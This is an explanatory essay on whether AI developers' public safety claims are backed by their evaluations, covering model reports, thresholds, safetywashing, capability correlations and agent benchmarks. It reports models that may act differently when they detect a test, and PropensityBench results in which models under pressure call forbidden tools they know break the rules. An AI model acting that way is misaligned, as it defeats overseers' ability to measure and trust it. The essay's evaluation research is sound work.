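# Reforming AI safety evaluation: what evidence a public safety claim should rest on

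## How AI developers make safety claims today

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish part of what they find. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, which let people compare models. The developer collects the results in a model report, which most companies call a "system card" or "model card".

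In a model report, the developer may also claim that the model is below some danger threshold, adequately safeguarded, or safe enough to release. No test establishes these safety claims by itself. Officials, customers and other researchers act on them, mostly without seeing the tests. A growing number of researchers, evaluators and lawmakers object that the published results often don't fully support the claims, and have proposed changes to how developers design, report and check the tests.

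### From test to release

Before anyone tests a model, its developer sets a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk at which the developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's count of twelve leading companies that published or updated a framework of such thresholds in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its thresholds for chemistry and biology are CB-1, which covers help with known weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones.

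Once a model exists, staff run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could give serious help with, for example, a biological or cyber attack. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. If testers prompt a model badly, a low score mostly reflects the prompting. Staff then compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the company adds safeguards (also called mitigations) such as refusal training, filters or monitoring. The company then writes the model report and decides whether to release the model.

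At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides whether to release a model. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's review of that model's February 2026 card, before he decides, one internal team evaluates the model for specific capabilities, a second criticises the work, and the result goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer, with some outside collaboration. Thezvi agreed with the release but thought the formal tests no longer determined the decision. By his account, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached its next threshold for autonomous research work, and released it on the basis of a survey of its own employees. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so the details may differ now.

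### One model report, read closely

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its *System Card* (2026) on 22 September 2026. The *System Card* describes three kinds of test, which support different claims.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence operation, using a variant with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide its ability. The variant did better than the previous model, Claude Opus 5, and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

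A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for the model, describes an automated audit that puts it through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic reports the best scores of any model so far, and says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep the limits it has been given. The known weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

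A safeguard test measures whether protections hold when someone tries to bypass them. One example is Anthropic's search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's restrictions.

Confusing a model's tendencies with its capabilities, or with the behavior of the released product, can make an AI system seem more or less dangerous than the evidence shows. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, where it acts on a computer instead of only answering, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in the released product, so the result describes the model's own tendencies and doesn't show how the product behaves. Similarly, a good audit score is not evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

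The table sorts some of the card's statements, in paraphrase, into measurements and conclusions.

| Statement about Opus 5.5 | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| It equals or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card | Measurement | Test scores |
| Its rate of harmless responses to single requests is slightly below Opus 5's | Measurement | Test scores |
| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace of development because of AI | Measurement, with some judgement | A choice of measures, and a view on which gains are due to AI |
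| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Result of a search | How hard the testers looked |
| It has CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities | Conclusion | Test results, a comparison with Mythos 5.1, and the wording of the threshold |
| It is far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers | Conclusion | Internal measures and judgement |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Conclusion | A separate risk report |

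Anthropic makes two kinds of safety claim about biology, and they need different evidence. For CB-1, the company accepts that the model has the capability and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as on two earlier models, so its claim that release is acceptable depends on those safeguards working. For CB-2, it claims that the model lacks the capability. Only capability tests, not safeguard tests, can provide evidence for or against that claim.

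The misalignment statement (misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) has the longest chain of support. For it, Anthropic refers the reader to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, before Opus 5.5 came out. The report's chapter on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and then lists limitations, one of which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is close in form to a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The risk rating has also changed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of the company's Fable 5 model as "very low"; by September the general assessment was "low". Each rating summarizes an argument and is not a direct measurement, so a reader who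 wants to know what changed has to go through the argument.

Anthropic also cites external testing in support of its conclusion on AI research ability, writing that the testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That sentence does not name the testers, but the launch page lists METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, among the outside evaluators. METR (2026) describes its work as a preliminary evaluation, with five test tasks and ten business days of access to the model. It examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR adds that the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements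 can be true, but a hurried reader of Anthropic's would think that a third-party assessor (a body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its practices) had confirmed the threshold decision.

### Scores and verdicts

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the table's two main kinds of statement descriptive and normative claims. A descriptive claim reports a result. In one of their invented examples, a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts on HarmBench, a public benchmark. A normative claim asserts that the model is safe enough, or adequately mitigated. It includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which is not part of any score.

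A 94% refusal rate shows that a model is safe enough to release only if several other conditions hold. The test prompts have to resemble what a real attacker would type, the scoring has to identify refusals correctly, and the tested version has to be the one on sale. Somebody also has to decide that the remaining 6% is tolerable, which depends on what those answers contain and how often people can try. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker making twelve attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 0.52). Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a high refusal rate can still leave a worrying level of risk.

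Authors rarely say whether a claim is descriptive or normative, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for deciding. A claim is normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue that a model should or should not be deployed, that a threshold has been crossed, or that mitigations are adequate. A general-knowledge score is descriptive unless it is used this way. They classify a HarmBench pass rate as normative. They wrote the rule for conference papers, but it also applies fairly easily to model reports. A developer could avoid it by publishing reassuring numbers and leaving readers to draw the conclusion. They partly address this by including any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous cyber-offence or self-replication, whatever its main finding.

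### Who relies on the claims

Business customers are among those who rely on developers' safety claims. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at the software firm Clio who let the model work unattended overnight, for more than 18 hours, across six of the company's code repositories. A firm that does this is relying on someone else's assurance that the model stays within its limits. Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, where many buyers will never read the model report.

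Governments are the other large audience for safety claims. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' definition, a statement counts as a frontier AI safety claim if it is likely to inform public governance, standards or procurement, whether or not that was the intent. Developers also rely on earlier claims, as Anthropic did when it based its CB-2 conclusion for Opus 5.5 in part on the one it had reached three weeks before for Mythos 5.1.

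### The common complaint, and a measure of it

The reformers disagree about remedies, but they all complain that an outsider usually cannot reach the published conclusion from the published evidence. Sometimes the developer has left out the method. In other cases the test measures something other than safety, which allows safetywashing, the practice of presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

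The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of what companies disclose. Its 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each specifying a piece of information and what counts as adequate disclosure of it. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Thirty-four of the indicators cover inputs, such as training data, computing hardware and energy use. The rest cover the model and its release, including tests of capability and risk, and what happens once people use it.

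The average score of 40 out of 100 measures how open companies are about the whole process of making a model, not how safe their models are. The 81-point gap in disclosure between IBM and xAI therefore does not show that IBM's models are safer. The score is also hard to compare with the 2024 average of 58, because the team changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was among the companies for which the team had to gather the information itself.

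The individual findings matter more for safety claims than the average does. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose a wide range of evaluations, but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some companies let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test items, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

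A larger survey of reporting, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% cut-off in about half the cases. The survey covers benchmarks of all kinds, so its figures describe general reporting habits more than the handling of dangerous-capability tests.

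### Three questions to ask of any claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what exactly a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide separates things one can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract properties such as intelligence. Claims about abstract properties need an argument for the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. The main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite as proof of general reasoning ability. The guide deals mainly with capability claims but says its method also fits claims about risk.

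The meaning of the claim that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities depends on the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic changed in 2026. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people seeking novel weapons, and now must be able to functionally substitute for scarce, world-class human expertise. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the model report but a revision in the policy itself. He seems right that it is harder to reach, since a model could help a great deal without replacing an expert. The claim about Opus 5.5 uses the new threshold, so it does not rule out that the model could give considerable help.

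According to the card's summary, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on a set of Anthropic's evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that had counted against that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are forms of a single model, and that Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has additional safeguards. The safety claim for Opus 5.5 therefore rests largely on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's outside assessment of that judgement, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that the newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026, several model releases earlier.

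It is hard to establish whether a safety claim matches the evidence behind it. The Stanford paper mostly deals with companies that claim a broad ability, such as "reasoning", after a model succeeds on a narrow test. A company that declares a capability absent instead infers a broad inability from failures on narrow tests, and that inference is only as good as the elicitation and the choice of tasks. Opus 5.5's persistent weaknesses are evidence that it could not stand in for an expert, but they would be stronger evidence if people outside Anthropic had helped choose the tasks it failed. MCNAIR asks for something close to this: new CB-2 evaluations developed with third parties, more evaluations run by people, and independent risk assessments.

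## Separating safety scores from capability scores

Safetywashing is possible because larger models trained on more data do better on almost any test with right answers. If someone labels such a test "safety", each new model looks safer than the last, even if the company did no safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to detect this and tried it on then-current models such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The results are now out of date, but the method still matters because later studies adjust or dispute it.

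"Safetywashing" can be deliberate or unintentional. A company may want to look responsible, or a researcher may describe capability work as safety work to please a funder. But people also tend to file research under safety simply because a safety team produced it, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Calculating the correlation

The method starts from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and Winogrande (common-sense puzzles). They rescaled each column to a mean of zero and a variance of one so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count more than the others.

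Principal component analysis then combined each model's 12 rescaled test scores into a single capability score. This method weights the tests so that the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible, and each model's total is its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, Llama-2 7B got −1.86 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B got −7.56. The capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variance across all the test scores, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

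Then they took the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, flipped them where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which depends only on how each set ranks the models. For n models without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. Four of the gaps are 1, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. At 0.8, a few neighbours can swap places, but the weak models stay near the bottom and the strong ones near the top.

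The result is the benchmark's capabilities correlation, which the paper gives as a percentage (0.8 becomes 80%). For comparison, maths scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. A negative figure means that more capable models did worse on the safety test.

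They also ran the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate, and got similar results. Scores on QuALITY, a reading test that researchers have used in safety experiments, had a 91.6% correlation with compute, so a developer could get a better "safety" score on it mostly by using more training compute.

### Which benchmarks track capability

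About half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation. The table gives some of the contrasts.

| Benchmark | What a good score indicates | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
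| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology, chemistry, cyber) | Lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues class both ETHICS and the sycophancy test as machine ethics, but the two were at opposite ends of the range in how their scores correlated with capability. ETHICS tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, and bigger models have more knowledge. The sycophancy test measures a tendency to flatter the user, which got worse with scale in these models. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

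Robustness tests show why the paper insists on measuring how closely safety scores track capability scores. Older robustness tests use tricky or altered text to make a model fail. AdvGLUE, for example, adds typos and distracting sentences to a standard language test called GLUE. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the matching parts of ordinary GLUE, so the attacks did almost nothing to make it a different test. Jailbreak tests, which people defend with much the same arguments, had low negative correlations. The paper concludes from such cases that abstract arguments are a bad guide to what counts as safety research, and it calls alignment theory, the tradition that relies on them, counterproductive. A set of correlations is weak support for such a broad conclusion, but it seems right that nobody could have distinguished these two groups of tests using only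 the arguments for them.

Part of the bias benchmark BBQ has been misused as a safety measure. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't settle the answer, and a biased model falls back on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability scores. In the "disambiguated" questions, the text does settle the answer, and the correlation was 76.8%. The BBQ paper clearly describes this second set as a control for reading comprehension, but Google DeepMind reported it among the safety results for its Gemma models.

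WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and Ren and colleagues counted fewer right answers as safer. The correlation of −87.5% for biology therefore means that more capable models usually score as less safe, though it's easy to misread as a sign that the test has little to do with capability. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP resistant to safetywashing because a developer can't improve the score by scaling up, only by removing or suppressing the knowledge.

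### A worked example: calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration is useful for safety because it lets users tell when to double-check an answer. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better.

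The Brier score is the sum of two terms. Write c for a stated confidence and p for the share of answers at that confidence which are right. The calibration term is the average of (p − c)², which is what we wanted to measure. The refinement term is the average of p(1 − p), and it does not involve the stated confidence at all. It gets small when p is close to 1, so an accurate model earns a good Brier score even if it judges its own reliability badly. Here are two invented models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer:

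| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (p) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Stated confidence (c) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Calibration term, (p − c)² | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Refinement term, p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is off by 15 points, yet B's Brier score is more than three times better. The last row, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the calibration term alone, so A scores better on it.

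Real models behaved the same way. Across the chat models, the Brier score on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. Ren and colleagues also found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not had chat training. A developer who tracked only the Brier score could easily miss that increase.

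The Brier score still works well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes. Problems arise when someone uses it to compare different models.

### The three recommendations

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation, and that designers build benchmarks that are decorrelated from capability, as RMS calibration error is. They also say developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress, meaning an improvement beyond what general capability gains would have brought. Because training methods change, the correlations need regular rechecking.

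Ren and colleagues prefer to build the control for general capability into the safety metric itself, so that nobody can forget to apply it. They argue that norms for using existing benchmarks properly, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, don't last. Early research on corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but follow-up work drifted to metrics that didn't. Once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to raise the score by any available means.

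*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, adds the more contentious advice that safety researchers should work on the safety properties that don't improve with scale or that get worse, because capability researchers will deliver the others anyway. A footnote adds an important qualification. A benchmark may correlate with capability because it fails to capture the safety property properly, including how that property might diverge from capability later. In that case, a rising score would be a poor reason to stop worrying about the property.

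### Objections, and the authors' replies

Some of the best criticism of the method came from the comments on the post. One commenter observed that the more capable models may also be newer, so their developers had more safety research to draw on. The correlation would then partly reflect the history of the industry and would be weak evidence about the benchmark. The commenter added that if the makers of the strongest models began removing hazardous knowledge from them, WMDP's correlation would turn positive even though its questions had stayed the same.

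One of the paper's authors agreed that nobody should read the correlations as intrinsic or causal, and described them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist with scale. The paper makes a stronger claim, that a high correlation "indicates that a safety benchmark is measuring capabilities". The reply also left out a partial answer from the paper, which tested 27 base models and still found correlations of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench. Most safety training happens after the base stage, so newer safety training can't be the whole explanation for those two correlations.

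The same commenter pointed out that people could game the correlation by picking a sample of models that makes a new benchmark look independent of capability, for instance by including more models with safety interventions. The author suggested computing correlations within one class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. This would help with the confounding, but a family may have only a handful of models, and rank correlations on so few are very unstable.

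Twenty-six models is still a small sample. If they were independent draws from a larger population (they aren't, since several come from the same developers), the usual approximation would give a 95% interval of roughly −60% to +10% for the −28.4% correlation on one of the jailbreak tests, and about 60% to 90% for the 82.2% correlation on ETHICS. So the high correlations are reliable enough to act on, but even the sign of the low ones is uncertain.

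Another commenter asked about slope, which appears in a figure in the paper but not in the methods section. According to the figure, a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing if its correlation and slope are both high. If scores on a benchmark rise from 90.0 to 90.5 as models get stronger, in perfect order, the Spearman correlation is 1. Yet no company could advertise half a point as a safety breakthrough, and a targeted safety method that added three points would stand out. The commenter suggested reporting how much scores vary across models, or else only the slope. An author conceded that the team had not thought very closely about the choice and had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure across benchmarks. The author also agreed that variance was the more natural way to put the point. Anyone who takes up the first recommendation should probably report both the correlation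 and the spread.

A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as the paper itself says. A test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. There is some evidence that this worry applies to real safety tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compares how tests with the same label rank the same models. Capability tests that share a label mostly rank models similarly. Safety tests labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often don't, and the correlations between them are frequently near zero or negative. If two refusal tests give conflicting results about which models refuse, at least one of them measures something narrower than its label suggests, and its low correlation with capability is little evidence that it is a good safety test.

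The largest limit is that the post explicitly excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of capability. Its analysis applies to "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to score well on. Dangerous-capability evaluations such as Anthropic's tests for CB-2 are diagnostic. A model that is better at biology ought to score higher on a test of dangerous biology, so a high correlation there is no defect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, notes that people may judge the stronger model less safe because it can do more. The capabilities correlation is therefore a check on claims about a model's tendencies and safeguards, and on claims of safety progress, but it has no bearing on a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

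The developer's claim also matters. Suppose a new model repeats fewer misconceptions than the old one only because it is bigger. The claim "this model is more truthful" is still true, and a hospital deciding whether to use the model has no reason to care where the improvement came from. But the developer can't say that its safety work produced the improvement, or that the model is safer overall. Ren and colleagues make the second point using their WMDP results. The scaling that raised truthfulness scores also gave the models more knowledge that could help an attacker.

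### A later audit, for AI agents

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether a developer who chose a model for an agent based on one safety score would choose the same model whichever benchmark the score came from. All five authors are independent researchers. They ran each model once per benchmark, and they call all their analyses exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. Some of the findings are simple arithmetic, however, and don't depend on any of this.

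The clearest case is R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). A program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 1.054/1.527 = 0.690.

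Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, yet its F1 was 0.702, barely above that of the program that reads nothing. Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of them, and its other published scores imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well. The headline metric therefore rates the two models about equally, despite their very different false-alarm rates.

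Statisticians have known about this weakness of F1 for years, and it is easy to fix. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives a constant answer a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A benchmark's makers could also print the score of a constant answer next to the models' scores.

Wang and colleagues then measured correlation with capability, much as Ren's team had, but used a simpler measure of capability, their own results on MMLU and on GPQA, the science test discussed earlier. Across 20 models, R-Judge's F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76 and its balanced accuracy at +0.71. Specificity, the share of harmless records a model clears, correlated at only +0.16. All three metrics were calculated from the same records and model answers. Whether R-Judge is effectively a capability test therefore depends on which metric is used, so a capabilities correlation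 describes a particular metric rather than the benchmark as a whole.

The audit also supports the concern about the choice of models. Across the first nine models, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, which would have ranked among the highest in the 2024 study. By 20 models, the correlation had fallen to 0.16. Early on, the team also thought it had found a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. On seven models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, which suggested that models less likely to flag harmless records were more willing to carry out harmful tasks. On 18 models, it was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the 18-model correlation is unstable,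 since leaving out one developer's models could move it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

Some evidence favours treating safety as a separate quantity. In a larger group of models, those with similar MMLU and GPQA scores differed a good deal in safety depending on which company had made them. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores also correlated at +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test on 19 models, though with a very wide interval (+0.17 to +0.97). The adjustment predicts each model's rank on both tests from its capability rank, then correlates the differences between the actual and predicted ranks. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree, and they do so for reasons other than general knowledge. This predicted agreement is better evidence about what a test measures than a low capabilities correlation by itself.

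AgentHarm can make a less capable model look safer, which is the opposite of safetywashing. Its score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models by this measure, and it also had one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have refused the tasks or just been bad at them, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

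### Building a test of tendencies

The second recommendation was to design capability out of the test, and *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., November 2025) is an elaborate attempt to do so. It gives a model a job in a simulated workplace and two tools for doing it, one safe and one forbidden. The model learns in advance that both tools would get the job done, and what harm the forbidden one would cause. Both are easy enough to use that the model's choice should reflect its propensity more than its skill.

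Every call to the safe tool returns an error, with a note that the fault lies elsewhere in the system. Meanwhile, the model receives up to 12 messages about deadlines, money, its own replacement or weak oversight, which become more urgent and come from increasingly senior people. The PropensityScore is the share of scenarios in which the model tries to use the forbidden tool at any point. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or acquiring resources), and each is run with six kinds of pressure.

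Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score under pressure, 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79.0%. When asked directly, the models identified the forbidden tool as against the rules in more than 99% of cases. The gap between ETHICS and the sycophancy test therefore also appears within this single benchmark, where models broke a rule they could identify. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings about its consequences stayed the same.

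Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10. They conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity, but their result shows only no sign of a strong link. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to +0.6. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the correlation. A figure caption relates the rating to propensity, so more capable models would be slightly worse, while the main text relates it to safety, so they would be slightly better. In addition, LMArena ratings measure what people like, which in Ren's study correlated with the broader capability score at only 62.1%.

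The test's design is better evidence than the correlation that safety is being measured separately from capability. Because the two tools do the same job, a more skilful model has no advantage. But the design also makes the test less realistic. Few workplaces have a safe option that never works next to a dangerous one that always does, and a model might recognise such an obvious dilemma as a test. The scores are useful for comparing models under the same pressure, but much less useful for predicting how often any of them would misbehave in an ordinary job.

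### Why some researchers want the two reported together

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that one can't interpret a model's safety score after fine-tuning without knowing whether the model still does its job. The team, from Canada's National Research Council, did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In fine-tuning, a customer trains an existing model further on their own data, for example to answer science questions. Earlier studies had found that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless.

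They fine-tuned four small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, and tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe questions. Two of the training sets, ARC and BoolQ, consist of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some models learned this format so thoroughly that they answered everything in it, replying to dangerous questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, the model that the team used as a judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe. A reply of "C" gives no harmful information, so these labels counted a loss of capability as a loss of safety.

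This can distort the results badly. The version of Qwen-4B that did best on ARC had a harmful-answer rate of 48.74%, up from 27.01% before fine-tuning, and at least some of that rise is probably due to this distortion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity roughly measures how unpredictable a text is for a language model, and very high values are a sign that a model has stopped producing sensible sentences.

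They also tested a remedy. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model alone and trains a small set of additional weights. SafeLoRA then adjusts those weights to stay closer to the direction in which the original safety training had moved the model. The team picked out the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA version for each model and task. Two of the cases look like this:

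| Model and task | Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school maths | Before fine-tuning | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| | LoRA | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% |
| Qwen-8B, science questions | Before fine-tuning | 23.73% | 6.80% |
| | LoRA | 77.73% | 5.71% |
| | SafeLoRA, safest | 67.80% | 6.57% |
| | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 75.93% | 9.74% |

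No single score would show how the versions differ in both safety and accuracy. Someone who looked only at the last column for Llama-8B would choose the safest version, which is hardly better at maths than the model was before training. The most accurate version is nearly as safe, and its accuracy is less than one point below that of ordinary LoRA. For Qwen-8B on the science questions, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse.

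The study is limited because its models are small, its questions are all in English, and SafeLoRA is only one of several such methods. The results also depended on the safety benchmark. After maths training, Llama-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another.

The Canadian team and Ren and colleagues make seemingly opposite recommendations, mostly because they are solving different problems. Ren's team compares many models to learn whether a safety score adds information beyond the capability score, while the Canadian team follows one model through a change to learn what the change made worse. A developer can use a decorrelated benchmark and also publish the capability results beside it.

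There is still disagreement about what to rely on. Ren and colleagues expect the norm of reporting two numbers together to erode, because marketing departments will quote the flattering number and drop the other. The BBQ episode suggests they have a point. But better-designed questions would not have prevented the Canadian team's single-letter answers, because the questions were fine. The model had lost the ability to reply in sentences, and a reader could only find that out from a measurement of something other than safety.

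## Connecting benchmark scores to real harm

Even a safety benchmark with none of the faults described so far only measures the share of a fixed list of prompts that a model handled well. Someone deciding whether to release the model wants to know how often it will hurt people, and how badly. Yu and colleagues, whose 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks was mentioned in the last section, examined how benchmark makers connect scores to harm and found that they mostly don't try.

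### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI fairness, and a preprint library, for papers that combined "benchmark" with a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", and kept those that introduced a safety benchmark. Two of them coded ten benchmarks as a trial, and the team revised its coding rules. After that, one author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They added benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new kinds of problem, at about 160, and continued to 210 to be sure.

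This is a good way to find out what goes wrong, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and the team asks readers to treat the counts as indicative. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% test only risks defined in advance, and 79% have the proportion of passes and fails as their main or only result. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a justification for the levels chosen. In about two-thirds of the benchmarks, the model gets one message and gives one reply.

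A pass/fail rate gives a crude joke the same weight as a usable attack plan. Yu and colleagues criticize HarmBench for this, since it combines very different kinds of harmful request into a single attack success rate.

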